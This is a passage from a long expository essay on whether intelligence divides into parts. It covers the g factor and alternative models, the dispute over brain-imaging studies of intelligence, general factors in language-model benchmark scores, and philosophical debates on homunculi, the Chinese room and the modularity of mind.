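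"Can planning be split up?" is too vague to answer, but a more specific version can be tested. Suppose three offices, one for money, one for ships and one for crew, each have a third as many people as an ordinary expedition planner's office, and may exchange one page of writing a week. Can they fit out an expedition to a place where none of them has sent one before, as well as the ordinary office could and in no more than twice the time? You could find out by trying it, and the answer might be yes for a voyage along the coast and no for one across an ocean.

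## Do mental test scores show one ability or many?

Psychologists have collected far more data on whether ability can be divided than on whether tasks or mechanisms can. In over a century of mental testing, they have found that for nearly every pair of tests, people who do better than average on one tend to do better on the other. This holds even for tests as different as defining words and picturing a shape from another angle. The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported the pattern in 1904, and *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) calls it perhaps the most replicated result in all of psychology. Anyone who thinks the mind is a collection of separate processes has to explain it.

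### Getting one factor out of a table

A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no tendency to rise or fall together. These correlations between five tests come from a larger table on the website of the Personality Project:

| | First letters | Four-letter words | Letter series | Letter groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence completion | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
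| First letters | | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Four-letter words | | | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Letter series | | | | 0.60 |

Factor analysis tries to explain a table like this with a few hidden quantities, called factors. The simplest model assumes that one factor, g, influences every test and that nothing else influences more than one of them. A test's correlation with g is called its "loading". Under these assumptions, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings.

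If a, b and c are the loadings of sentence completion, first letters and letter series, then to match the table, ab must be 0.46, ac 0.40 and bc 0.38. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives a² = 0.48, so a is about 0.70. The same method gives b = 0.66 and c = 0.57. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in that test's scores that g accounts for, in this case 48, 44 and 33 per cent.

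This is not yet evidence for g, because three loadings can nearly always fit three correlations. A fourth test provides the first check. Judging by its correlations with sentence completion and letter series, the four-letter words test should have a loading of about 0.65, which predicts a correlation of about 0.43 with first letters. The actual correlation is 0.67, which is higher than g can explain. Judging by their names, both tests involve thinking of words that fit a spelling rule. The same calculation for letter groups predicts a correlation of 0.33 with letter series, but the actual correlation is 0.60.

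### Spearman's one and Thurstone's several

Spearman thought each test measured g plus something specific to that test. He took g to be a real common cause, possibly some kind of mental energy. Clusters like the two in the table were a problem for his theory, which implied that no two tests should share anything except g.

In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone instead proposed a set of "primary mental abilities", each responsible for one cluster and unrelated to the rest. This explained the clusters but not the correlations between them, which run from 0.36 to 0.46 in the table above. Later researchers let the abilities correlate and added a general factor above them to account for the correlations. The best-known scheme of this kind is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model. *More Than "Just 1 g"?* (Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues, 2026) describes it as usually having three levels,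 with g at the top, groups of similar abilities in the middle, and the narrowest abilities at the bottom.

Kovacs and Conway quote estimates that g accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the total variation in a diverse set of tests. But Carroll (1994) pointed out that g accounts for only a little more than half of what an average test has in common with other tests, and the lower factors account for the rest. A description of test scores therefore needs both one general ability and many specific ones, in roughly equal measure.

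Whether g exists in anyone's head is a separate question. A model that leaves out g and lets the abilities correlate fits the scores at least as well, because adding g only restricts how they may correlate. Kovacs and Conway also stress that, as a matter of algebra, any table of entirely positive correlations yields a general factor on which every test loads positively. Finding g was therefore not a further discovery once Spearman had found the positive correlations.

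### A general factor made of thousands of unrelated things

Godfrey Thomson, a British educational psychologist, argued in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor* (Thomson, 1916) that Spearman's evidence was consistent with a general ability and equally consistent with there being none. He used throws of dice to imitate test scores. If two "tests" are each scored by adding up ten dice, and four of the dice are common to both, the totals will correlate at 0.4 even though no die influences another.

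In the general case, suppose that the mind contains N elements, that people differ in the strength of each, and that strength in one element is unrelated to strength in any other. Let each element's strength have a variance of 1. One test draws on a fraction p of the elements, chosen at random, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths in those elements. A second test draws on a fraction q, chosen independently of the first.

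1. The first test adds up about pN independent elements, so its variance is pN. The variance of the second is qN.
2. The tests have about pqN elements in common. Only these make the two scores vary together, so the covariance is pqN.
3. A correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances. The expected correlation is therefore pqN / √(pN × qN), which is √(pq).

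With 10,000 elements, p = 0.64 and q = 0.36, the tests use 6,400 and 3,600 elements and share about 2,304. Dividing 2,304 by √(6,400 × 3,600), which is 4,800, gives 0.48. The number of elements cancels out, so a million would give the same answer.

Since √(pq) is just √p times √q, each correlation is the product of one number for each test. That is exactly the pattern that a single common cause would produce. Four tests that draw on 81, 64, 49 and 36 per cent of the elements have expected correlations of:

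| | Test B (64%) | Test C (49%) | Test D (36%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test A (81%) | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Test B | | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Test C | | | 0.42 |

By the method used earlier, tests A, B and C have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Test A's correlation with D then gives D a loading of 0.6, which correctly predicts D's correlations with B and C, 0.48 and 0.42. The real tests failed this check, but these imaginary ones pass it exactly, even though the model contains no general process. The "hierarchy" in Thomson's title is a feature of tables like this one. As he explained in *On the cause of hierarchical order among the correlation coefficients* (1919), if you rank the tests by how strongly they correlate with one of them, the order is much the same whichever one you pick.

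g can still be understood as the total of a person's strengths in all 10,000 elements, since each test's correlation with that total is √p, the same as its loading. This is much like a person's wealth, which is the total of their savings, house and shares. Wealth is real and predicts a good deal about people's lives without being an additional possession, and in the same way g is not an additional element.

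Thomson's model can do without a general process only because every test uses a very large selection of small processes, and these selections overlap heavily. The model therefore does not describe a set of separate, specialised processes either. If two tests each draw on the same fraction of the small processes, their correlation equals that fraction. Tests that correlate at 0.4, as many do, would each have to use 40 per cent of all the processes in the mind.

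Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, thinks people make too much of the disagreement. On his reading, Thomson's model restates Spearman's ideas from a different starting point, and Thomson himself denied believing that it described how the mind physically works. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, agree that nobody can tell the two models apart statistically, but they think the models imply radically different accounts of the brain. That difference is the one that matters for whether intelligence has parts. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his notes on *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), wonders whether some feature of the scores other than their correlations might separate the models, though he isn't sure his suggestion works.

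### Abilities that help one another grow

In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another way to get a general factor without a general cause. In their theory, called mutualism, abilities start out separate and help one another develop. A child with a large vocabulary follows explanations more easily and so gets better at reasoning, and better reasoning helps the child work out what new words mean. They borrowed the mathematics from models of species that benefit each other:

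dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ, with the sum taken over every ability j other than i

Here xᵢ is the current level of ability i, aᵢ is how fast it grows, Kᵢ is the level it would reach alone, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. The first term describes growth that levels off at Kᵢ, and the second adds the help from other abilities. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + ΣⱼMᵢⱼxⱼ.

Suppose there are only two abilities, M is 0.2 in both directions, and a child's own limits are 100 for vocabulary and 60 for reasoning. Solving the two equations gives final levels of about 117 and 83, so each ability is partly a result of the other. Across many children whose two limits vary equally and are unrelated, the two final levels will correlate at 2M/(1 + M²), or about 0.38, which is close to many of the correlations in the real table.

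Unlike Thomson's model, mutualism implies that raising one ability can raise another even if the two have no elements in common. If something raised the child's limit for vocabulary by 10, reasoning would eventually rise by about 2. Testing this means following the same people for years, since a table of adult scores can't show how the correlations arose.

### A few processes that nearly every test needs

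Kovacs and Conway's own theory starts from experiments on attention and memory. They think that every test question requires some processes specific to its subject, such as rotating an image, and some "executive" processes. The executive processes keep the goal in mind, update the information a person is working with, and shut out distractions. In their theory, verbal and spatial scores correlate because both kinds of question draw on the executive processes, even though they share few of the specific ones.

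John Duncan's experiments on "goal neglect" show what an executive failure looks like. People watched two streams of letters and digits on a screen and had to read aloud only the letters from one side. Late in each trial, a plus or minus sign showed which side to watch from then on. Hardly anyone who scored above average on a test of reasoning with unfamiliar patterns ignored the sign, but almost everyone who scored more than one standard deviation below average (an IQ below 85) did. They had understood the rule, because they could still repeat it correctly at the end, and they performed normally when an experimenter pointed out their errors after each trial. In later experiments, adding more items to watch made no difference, but more complicated instructions made the neglect worse.

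The theory includes a formula for a person's chance of answering a question correctly. The question belongs to several domains, such as executive and spatial. Within a domain, a person's strengths add up, so one process can make up for another. Across domains, the chances multiply:

P(correct) = ∏ₗ 1 / (1 + e^(−Sₗ)), where Sₗ = Σₘ aₗ(θₗₘ − bₗ)

θₗₘ is the person's level on process m in domain l, bₗ is how hard the question is in that domain, and aₗ is how sharply the question separates strong people from weak ones there. Suppose that Ann would get through the spatial part of a puzzle 95 per cent of the time and Bill 70 per cent. If both manage the executive part 95 per cent of the time, their chances of solving it are 90 and 67 per cent. If both manage it only half the time, their chances are 48 and 35 per cent. The gap between them has shrunk from about 24 points to under 13, although their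 spatial abilities are the same as before. A weak executive domain acts as a bottleneck and hides other differences. According to Kovacs and Conway, this is why tests correlate more strongly in groups of lower ability.

On this theory, g is a result of the correlations. Kovacs and Conway compare it with socioeconomic status, which summarises income, education and occupation but doesn't cause them. They insist that there are several executive processes and that these are independent. Still, their theory is much closer to Spearman's than Thomson's was, because it proposes a small set of processes that nearly every hard question requires, while Thomson proposed thousands of elements. These executive processes would be a serious obstacle to removing one specialised process at a time while leaving the rest of the mind working.

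Douglas Detterman, an American psychologist, had also argued that intelligence is a system of separate processes and that g comes from a limited number of them. Kovacs and Conway cite his review of very simple tasks. Scores on these tasks didn't correlate with one another, but each correlated with g, and together they explained a substantial part of it. Such tasks rarely correlate with IQ above 0.3. A task at that limit accounts for 0.3², or 9 per cent, of the variation in IQ, and when tasks are unrelated their shares add. Five would account for 45 per cent, and about eleven would account for all of it. Eleven is a rough guide, because measurement error makes each task's correlation look weaker than it is. Tests of working memory have correlations as high as 0.8, but they involve several processes at once.

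### Sixteen brains and 44,000 volunteers

Brain scans might help us choose between these theories if test scores can't. Adam Hampshire and colleagues used both in *Fractionating Human Intelligence* (2012). More than 44,000 people took twelve tests online, including remembering sequences of digits, rotating shapes and planning moves. Another sixteen took the same tests in a scanner that tracks blood flow in the brain. The researchers reported three components in the online scores: short-term memory, reasoning and verbal ability. They matched short-term memory and reasoning to separate networks within the brain areas that become active during many kinds of difficult task. They concluded that there was no single general factor, and their university announced that the work "debunks the IQ myth".

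Haier, Karama and colleagues (2014), in *A comment on "Fractionating Intelligence" and the peer review process*, objected above all to a step called rotation. When an analysis finds two factors, each test can be plotted as a point, with its loadings as the coordinates. Rotation turns the axes, which changes the coordinates but doesn't move the points. Suppose that a word test has loadings of (0.7, 0.5) and a shape test has (0.7, −0.5). Both depend strongly on the first factor, which looks like general ability. Turning the axes by 45 degrees changes the loadings to about (0.85, 0.14) and (0.14, 0.85), which look like two nearly separate abilities. The correlation between the tests, found by multiplying their loadings on each factor and adding the products, is 0.24 both before and after rotation.

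Hampshire and colleagues had used a rotation that forces the factors to be independent. Haier and colleagues pointed out that before this rotation, the scans showed a general factor as strong as the one usually found in test scores. They thought Hampshire's group had assumed the factors were independent and presented this as a finding. They also complained that the paper didn't give the ages, sexes or range of ability of the sixteen people scanned, and that averaging the scans had removed the differences between individuals. They wrote that relating those averages to differences among the volunteers was like using average test scores from counties in Massachusetts to understand why people in China differ.

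In their reply, *RE*, Hampshire and Owen (2014) argued that the scans can show how the factors should be rotated. Across the twelve tests, activity rose and fell together within each of two groups of brain regions but was unrelated between the groups, so a factor that mixed them would misdescribe the brain. The rotated factors from the scans and the scores also correlated above 0.8 in a whole-brain analysis. The unrotated general factors correlated at only 0.38, which was not statistically significant. This counts against Haier and colleagues, who had expected any other solution to match about as well. But with only twelve tests, a correlation has to reach nearly 0.6 to be significant, so 0.38 doesn't rule out a real link.

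Both sides accepted that two networks could still have closely related strengths. A person with an efficient memory network might usually have an efficient reasoning network too. Hampshire and Owen examined this by simulating people whose network strengths correlated to various degrees. They calculated the simulated test scores from how much each test activated each network, then ran a factor analysis. The real scores looked most like the simulations in which the strengths were unrelated. They explained g by proposing that most tests use both networks, which is close to Thomson's idea but with a handful of parts instead of thousands.

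Their simulations don't settle whether anything general remains. They acknowledge that an additional general network would have had the same effect as correlated network strengths, as would measuring activity from a lower baseline. The near-zero estimate therefore depends partly on what they counted as no activity. They made a good case that the tests draw on different networks in different proportions, and that this mixing inflates g. Their case that nothing general remains is weaker, because they never measured how strong each network was in each person.

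### The same pattern in language models

Researchers compare language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, by giving them standard sets of questions called benchmarks. A model that beats another on one benchmark usually beats it on most others too. If all the correlations between benchmark scores are positive, a factor analysis will find a general factor, for the algebraic reason given above. But the models being compared often differ hugely in size and amount of training text.

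A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Four small models have algebra and translation scores of (20, 20), (20, 40), (40, 20) and (40, 40), so the two scores are uncorrelated among them. Four large models have the same scores with 40 added to each. Across all eight models, algebra and translation correlate at 0.8, entirely because of the difference in size. Similarly, vocabulary and shoe size correlate in a school that takes children from five to fifteen, because both increase with age.

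One could test how much of a real general factor has this origin by comparing models of the same size with similar training and checking whether those better at algebra are still better at translation. Shared training data can also produce correlations for a less interesting reason, if one company's models have seen more questions like those in the benchmarks. Even if size explained the entire factor, it would still be unclear what size improves. Extra capacity might strengthen one process that every benchmark uses, or it might give each of many separate skills more room.

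### What differences between people can show about one person

The psychologist Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of g, didn't think it was a mental process. He wrote that "a process could be discovered by observing one person", whereas finding a factor requires many people. Kovacs and Conway agree. Someone who does well on a vocabulary test will probably do well at rotating shapes too, but it doesn't follow that both results come from one ability. Two abilities can go together for other reasons, as tasting and timing did for the cooks who learned both in good restaurants.

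Jensen suspected that g reflected something like the speed of mental operations, which would affect every process in the brain without being one of them. The condition of the brain's long-distance connections may also contribute, but it explains only about 10 per cent of the variation in g in the research that Kovacs and Conway cite. If either idea is right, a mind could consist entirely of separate processes and still produce a strong general factor, because all of the processes would work a little better in some people than in others.

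A process can also be essential to solving a problem without affecting how people's scores differ. Kovacs and Conway describe a puzzle in which one has to notice that triangles come in three colours. Nobody can solve it reliably without seeing colour, but among people with normal sight, small differences in colour vision don't affect who gets it right. Among people with poor colour vision, such differences may explain much of the variation in scores. Factor analysis can only detect what varies among the people tested, which is why Kovacs and Conway remark that the last survivor of a meteor strike would still have mental abilities but would not have g.

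Test scores can rule out some accounts of how mental abilities are related. If two abilities were unrelated across a large and varied population, they couldn't both depend heavily on a process that differed between people, unless something else cancelled its effect. Scores on tests of reasoning with abstract patterns have risen by as much as 15 IQ points in a generation, while vocabulary and mental arithmetic gained only two or three points in half a century. These gains can't have come from an improvement in one ability that affects all of these scores equally.

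Brain injuries provide more direct evidence, from within one person. Some damage spatial abilities and spare verbal ones, and others do the reverse. Kovacs and Conway argue that this would be impossible if people used the same ability for both. But defenders of g can reply that the injuries damage only the more specific abilities below g in the hierarchy. If an injury ruins a woman's map-reading but leaves her conversation intact, then map-reading needs something that conversation doesn't. Both may still depend on another process that the injury didn't damage.

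## Can intelligence be made of unintelligent parts, and is some thinking too interconnected to split?

A process that several abilities share may still have parts of its own. Philosophers have given two reasons to doubt that a mind can be broken down completely. If its parts are intelligent, listing them doesn't explain intelligence. If they aren't, they may be unable to do the kind of thinking in which anything a person knows could be relevant.

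### The observer inside the observer

Suppose someone explains how a woman recognises her brother in a crowded station by saying that her eyes send a picture to an observer in her brain, who recognises him. The observer has to do what the woman did, so either he needs a smaller observer inside his head, and the explanation never ends, or he can manage without one, and there was no reason to assume the woman couldn't. Philosophers call this observer a homunculus, Latin for "little man". According to the Principia Cybernetica Web, a reference site on systems theory, people end up assuming a homunculus whenever they look for the one place in the brain where decisions happen, because whatever is there must still perceive what happens outside it.

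As an argument against decomposing intelligence, this has three steps:

1. To explain an ability by parts, one has to give each part a job.
2. At least one of the parts will need intelligence to do its job.
3. An explanation that relies on an intelligent part hasn't explained intelligence.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett could accept all of this about a single level of description, because he thought the parts one level down could be less intelligent. Dennett (2008), in *Competition in the brain*, quotes the version of this answer that he published in 1978. A programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English first divides the system into subsystems that evaluate, remember, discriminate and so on. These subsystems are homunculi, but each has a smaller job than the whole. The programmer then divides each into several less clever ones, until the hardest job left is picking the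 larger of two numbers, which a machine can do.

Seven clerks can find the largest of eight three-digit numbers by running a knockout tournament. Four clerks compare a pair each, two compare the winners, and the last compares the two numbers that remain. No clerk sees more than two numbers. Each clerk can compare the hundreds first, then the tens if the hundreds are equal, then the units if the tens are equal too, so he could pass the work to an assistant who can only compare single digits. There are only 100 possible pairs of digits, so a printed card listing the answer for each pair could replace the assistant.

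In Dennett's answer, the regress stops because the jobs get easier at each level and there are only a few levels. His answer doesn't work for a design in which one box on the flow chart has a job as hard as the original. For example, if a designer labels a box "decide what is relevant" and never says how it does so, the box still needs the intelligence that the design was supposed to explain.

By 2008 Dennett still thought his answer was basically right, but he regretted comparing the homunculi to a committee. A computer distributes power evenly to its circuits, so they don't have to compete for it. He had come to believe that neurons compete for energy, raw materials and influence over other neurons. He still held that a machine could replace any single neuron, but he thought he had stopped the regress at least one step too early. If he is right, a chart of neatly separated departments may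 describe a brain poorly, even though every part of the brain is unintelligent.

### Builder

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, applied the same strategy to a child playing with blocks. He and his students had spent years getting a robot with a camera and a mechanical hand to do this. In *The World of Blocks*, a chapter of his book *The Society of Mind*, he imagines that the child's mind contains many small processes, which he calls agents. (These are far simpler than the agents in Legg and Hutter's formula.) One of them, Builder, makes towers. Minsky explains in *Hierarchies* that Builder only switches on three other agents, Begin, Add and End. Add switches on Find, Get and Put. These rely on lower-level agents such as Move and Grasp, and eventually on the ones that work the muscles.

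From outside, Minsky's Builder seems to know how to build towers, but inside it is a few switches that turn one another on and off. Minsky calls Builder an "agency" when he means the whole working group, which seems to know its job, and an "agent" when he means the switch itself, which knows nothing. He compares this with a car's steering wheel, which the driver treats as a device for changing direction and the mechanic treats as something that turns a shaft. The knowledge of how to build a tower isn't in any one agent, so an explanation has to cover how the agents are connected as well as list them.

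Minsky tells his readers to check at every step that none of the agents is itself intelligent. Otherwise the theory would be like the nineteenth-century chess-playing machine that had a man hidden inside. The agent Find comes close to failing this check. A block that is holding up the tower is easy to see and grasp, but taking it would bring the tower down, so Find has to tell which blocks are available. Minsky admits that this seems to require some understanding of both the scene and the goal. By his rule, he must replace Find with a group of simpler agents.

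He discusses a related difficulty in *Communication Among Agents*. The agent Get is too specialised to interpret a request to fetch an apple and put it in a pail, so it is unclear how it could fetch the apple rather than a fork. One solution is that other agents narrow down the scene first. If the visual agents are already set to pick out apples, Get only has to reach for whatever they have picked out. Get can be this simple only because the rest of the system has already selected the object.

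This is much like de Prony's adders, who didn't need to understand logarithms because the mathematicians had arranged their work. Natural selection and practice can arrange the agents in a child's mind without a clever designer. But practice only works in a creature that can learn, so anyone who explains Builder this way must also show that learning is made of unintelligent parts.

### A room that answers in Chinese

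Dennett and Minsky describe how simple parts could produce intelligent behaviour. The philosopher John Searle thought something would still be missing. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned, and storms out without paying. The program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although this isn't in the story. Some researchers said such programs literally understood the stories.

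Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in two more batches, with rules in English for matching symbols by shape and choosing which ones to pass back. He doesn't know that these two batches are a story and some questions about it, or that the symbols he sends out are answers. After enough practice, his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He has done everything a computer running the program would do, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. If his argument works, it applies to every program, whereas Block's lookup machine was a counterexample based on one peculiar program.

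The most common reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley, was that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, stored symbols and scratch paper, and that the system understands Chinese. On this view, looking for understanding in the man is like looking for tower-building in the switch called Builder. One writer, answering Searle in a letter to The New York Review of Books, says the reply's main point is a distinction of levels, and complains that calling the rest of the system "bits of paper" makes the system sound hardly different from a man alone.

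Searle replies that the man could memorise the rules and all the symbols and do the work in his head, outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle argues that the system can't understand Chinese either, because it is just a part of him.

This last step is doubtful. Suppose a man who has never heard of chess memorises a program that turns one string of digits into another. Someone else uses the digits to represent chess moves, and the man's replies would beat a grandmaster. He wouldn't know what a bishop was, but it would still be reasonable to say that a process in his head was playing good chess, because his moves win games. A process inside a person can therefore have an ability that the person can't use or describe, and Searle needs to show that understanding is different.

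Searle compares two parts of the man in his Chinese room. The part that deals with English connects the word "hamburger" with hamburgers, while the part that deals with Chinese connects squiggles only with other squiggles. Critics suggested putting the computer in a robot with a television camera, so that it could connect words with things. Searle answered that the camera would only supply more symbols, and that a man shuffling them inside the robot still wouldn't know what any of them meant. In that version he calls himself "the robot's homunculus", though one who doesn't know what is going on.

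Searle also complains that if having an input, an output and a program in between is enough for understanding, then his stomach understands something, because at some level of description it processes information. A supporter of the systems reply could answer that a stomach can't hold a conversation. That is a good answer to the question of which systems behave intelligently, but it doesn't settle which of them understand anything, because Searle already accepts that the room's conversation is perfect.

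The room can't refute the claim that unintelligent steps can add up to intelligent behaviour, because Searle assumes they can when he supposes that the rules work. For the same reason, the room isn't evidence for the claim either.

Searle also does not deny that understanding can come from parts that lack it. He calls the brain a machine and says it can think because of its particular biological structure. None of its neurons understands English. He objects to the idea that the program alone is enough for understanding, whatever it runs on. Even if he is right, a mind could still consist of parts that understand nothing, provided they were the right kind of physical parts.

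### What a module is

Atoms are unintelligent parts of any intelligent system, so the useful question is whether the system also has larger parts that do separate jobs with limited information. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought the mind has such parts for seeing and for understanding speech, but not for deciding what to believe.

Fodor (1983), in *Modularity of Mind*, called these parts modules. He didn't define the word strictly, and treated being a module as a matter of degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists nine features that a module typically has:

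| Feature | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Domain specificity | It deals with a narrow range of inputs | Recognising faces |
| Mandatory operation | It runs whether or not you want it to | English speakers can't hear English as mere noise |
| Limited central access | You can't observe its intermediate steps | You are aware of what a sentence means, not how you worked it out |
| Speed | It takes half a second or less | People can repeat speech about a quarter of a second behind the speaker |
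| Encapsulation | It can't use what the rest of the mind knows | Some illusions persist after you know the truth |
| Shallow output | It produces simple classifications | "Dog" or "chair", but not "proton" |
| Fixed neural architecture | It has its own brain circuitry | An area for colour vision |
| Characteristic breakdown | Damage can affect it alone | Losing the ability to recognise faces |
| Characteristic development | It matures on a typical schedule | Single words at about 12 months, complex grammar at 24 |

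Encapsulation is the most important of these. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing inwards and the other has them pointing outwards. They still look unequal after the viewer measures them, because the visual system can't use what the viewer has learned. That is a handicap here, but it also means the visual system never has to search through everything the viewer knows.

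Even hearing may not be fully encapsulated. When a cough replaces the first sound of the second word in "The *eel is on the axle", people hear "wheel". If the sentence ends with "orange" instead, they hear "peel". This suggests that they use the meaning of the sentence to work out the sound. Many similar findings about vision have turned out to be weaker. In one experiment, people who had thrown a heavy ball at a target judged it farther away than people who had thrown a light one did. The difference disappeared when people in a later experiment were asked to report only how far away the target looked, so the effort of throwing had probably affected their judgment and not their sight.

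### The Sun and the age of life

Fodor's argument about belief has these steps:

1. Central systems, as he calls the ones that aren't for perception or language, decide what a person believes.
2. Any fact that the person knows may be relevant to any belief, and some of the reasons for accepting a belief depend on the whole set of beliefs.
3. An encapsulated system can't work in this way, because it can't use most of what the person knows.
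4. Modules are encapsulated.
5. Central systems are therefore not modules.

Fodor calls the first property in step 2 "isotropic" and the second "Quinean", after the philosopher W. V. Quine. He borrowed both ideas from science, where he thought botany could in principle constrain astronomy "if only we could think of ways to make them connect". Peter Carruthers, a philosopher who disagrees with Fodor about modules, gives a real example that links the physics of the Sun with the theory of evolution.

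In 1859 Charles Darwin estimated from the rate of erosion that a valley in southern England had taken about 300 million years to form. He needed periods that long for natural selection to produce the species we see. The physicist Lord Kelvin objected that the Sun could not have shone for that long. The best heat source he knew of was gravity, which releases energy as the Sun's material falls inwards. In modern figures, that would have supplied about 4 × 10⁴¹ joules. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ joules a second, so the supply would last 10¹⁵ seconds, or roughly 30 million years.

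In the twentieth century, physicists discovered that the Sun fuses hydrogen into helium, which turns about 0.7 per cent of the hydrogen's mass into energy. If a tenth of the Sun's mass fuses, this releases around 1.3 × 10⁴⁴ joules, enough to keep the Sun shining for some 10 billion years. This discovery in nuclear physics removed a serious objection to Darwin's theory of evolution.

A module for reasoning about living things, with its own store of facts about fossils, breeding and erosion, could never have discovered Kelvin's objection or the answer to it. An engineer could add the maximum age of the Sun to the store, but only after somebody had realised that it mattered. The engineer couldn't have added every distant fact that might matter, because that would mean adding everything, and the module would no longer be encapsulated.

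The example also shows a weakness in Fodor's analogy between scientists and ordinary thinkers. Many specialists took part in this dispute over several decades and published their results for one another. Science may be able to connect anything with anything, even though no single scientist can. The psychologist John Morton, replying to Fodor in *Too little and too latent* (1985), doubted that his own beliefs had the integrity Fodor claimed for his. People often know two facts for years before noticing that one contradicts the other. But Fodor's argument requires only that ordinary thinking be more open to distant facts than a module would allow, a claim the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as hard to deny.

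### The cost of considering everything

Simplicity is one of the properties that belong to a whole set of beliefs, so the same belief can make one person's view of the world simpler and another's more complicated. Suppose two householders hear scratching in the roof at dawn and wonder whether there are squirrels. One has also found a gnawed cable and nutshells in the gutter, so squirrels would explain three things. The other knows that her heating pipes scrape against a beam when they warm up at dawn, so squirrels would add a cause she doesn't need.

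In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), Fodor used this point against the theory that all thinking is computation. A computer responds to the form of symbols, and the sentence "There are squirrels in the roof" has the same form in both houses. A process that examined only that sentence couldn't tell whether it made things simpler. In principle, the process could also examine all the householder's other beliefs, which differ in form between the houses. But Fodor thought that a person has far too many beliefs to go through them all every time a new idea comes up.

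Rough numbers illustrate his worry. If a person has 100,000 beliefs and can check a million combinations a second, comparing one new idea with each belief takes a tenth of a second. Checking every pair of beliefs takes about 83 minutes, and every group of three takes more than five years. Kelvin's objection combined at least three facts, about how much heat the Sun gives off, where it comes from and how long evolution needs.

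In the 1960s, researchers in artificial intelligence met a version of this difficulty, which they call the frame problem. They wanted programs to reason about actions without a separate statement for everything an action leaves unchanged. For example, moving a chair doesn't alter the colour of the walls. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, they have more or less solved this as a technical problem in logic. Philosophers have a harder version, which is to explain how a creature with many beliefs can keep them up to date when it acts.

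Dennett illustrated the philosophers' version with a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room containing a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The designers build a second robot that works out all the consequences of its actions. The bomb explodes just after this robot has proved that pulling the wagon out won't change the colour of the walls. The third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but the bomb goes off while it is still picking out thousands of irrelevant ones to ignore.

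The third robot fails because it examines each consequence before deciding to ignore it. People evidently don't do this. They may miss some relevant facts but usually think of enough in time. Someone who accepts Dennett's answer to the regress can't explain this by saying that something inside people knows what to look for.

### Modules all the way up

Others conclude that the mind can't be doing unrestricted thinking, since it would take so long, and so must consist entirely of modules. This view is called massive modularity. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby compared the mind to a Swiss Army knife. They argued that our ancestors repeatedly faced certain problems, such as finding food and choosing mates. Specialised mechanisms solve such problems faster and more reliably than general ones, they argued, so natural selection would have favoured a mind with many of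 them. Dan Sperber extended modules to reasoning and planning.

The doubtful premise is that specialised mechanisms are better. Richard Samuels objected that a few general mechanisms with a library of specialised programs might do just as well. A cook with one good knife and a shelf of recipes can make as many dishes as a cook with a separate gadget for each. So showing that people have a lot of specialised knowledge doesn't show that they have many separate mechanisms.

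Carruthers also makes an argument that resembles Simon's parable of the watchmakers. Evolution builds complex things a little at a time, and it could hardly improve one part if every change upset all the others. He concludes that complex organisms, including their minds, must have parts that can change separately. Critics answer that some traits don't change separately. For instance, the number of lungs depends on the same developmental processes that make the body symmetrical, and evolution seems limited in how far it can enlarge one area of the brain without enlarging others.

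Carruthers's argument from the limits on computation bears most directly on Fodor. In *On Fodor's Problem*, he accepts that someone has to explain how modules could produce distinctively human thought, and he argues that computations probably have to be modular if a brain is to finish them in time. Samuels found a gap in this argument too. A process must not consult everything, but it doesn't follow that some information has to be out of its reach. With a good way of searching, such as opening at the right letter, a reader can find an address in a directory with a million entries even though every page is available. Beliefs are harder to search this way because a relevant fact may not be listed under the topic. The fusion of hydrogen, for example, is relevant to evolution, but no directory lists it there.

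To make massive modularity plausible, Carruthers also weakens the definition of a module. Fodor's modules can't use any outside information while they work. Carruthers lets a module use some of it, but not all. This avoids Fodor's argument, but it also means that many more kinds of system count as modular. H. Clark Barrett and Robert Kurzban go further and count any mechanism with a specialised function as a module. By their definition, a company's legal department would be a module even if its lawyers read every document the company had.

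Some psychologists think the two sides are therefore talking past each other, since one uses "module" to mean specialised function and the other uses it to mean restricted information. Others reply that most supporters of massive modularity also claim each mechanism has its own subject matter, so the two sides still have something to disagree about. Villena (2023), in *Massive Modularity*, asks whether the hypothesis describes the mind or is better understood as a rule of thumb for making discoveries.

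### Messages that anyone may read

Fodor raised a problem for any mind made entirely of specialists. Suppose the visual system detects a man holding out a coin. Something has to send this information to the module for trading, the module for detecting threats, or both. If a dispatcher does this, it must be able to handle information on every subject, so it isn't a specialist.

Barrett proposed a design without a dispatcher. The perceptual systems put all their reports into a common pool. Each specialist responds only to the reports that match its own template, much as an enzyme binds only to molecules of a certain shape. It processes them and puts the results back in the pool, where other specialists may respond to them. Nothing needs to understand the whole pool. The report about the coin might activate the trading module and the threat module at the same time, without either needing information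 about the other.

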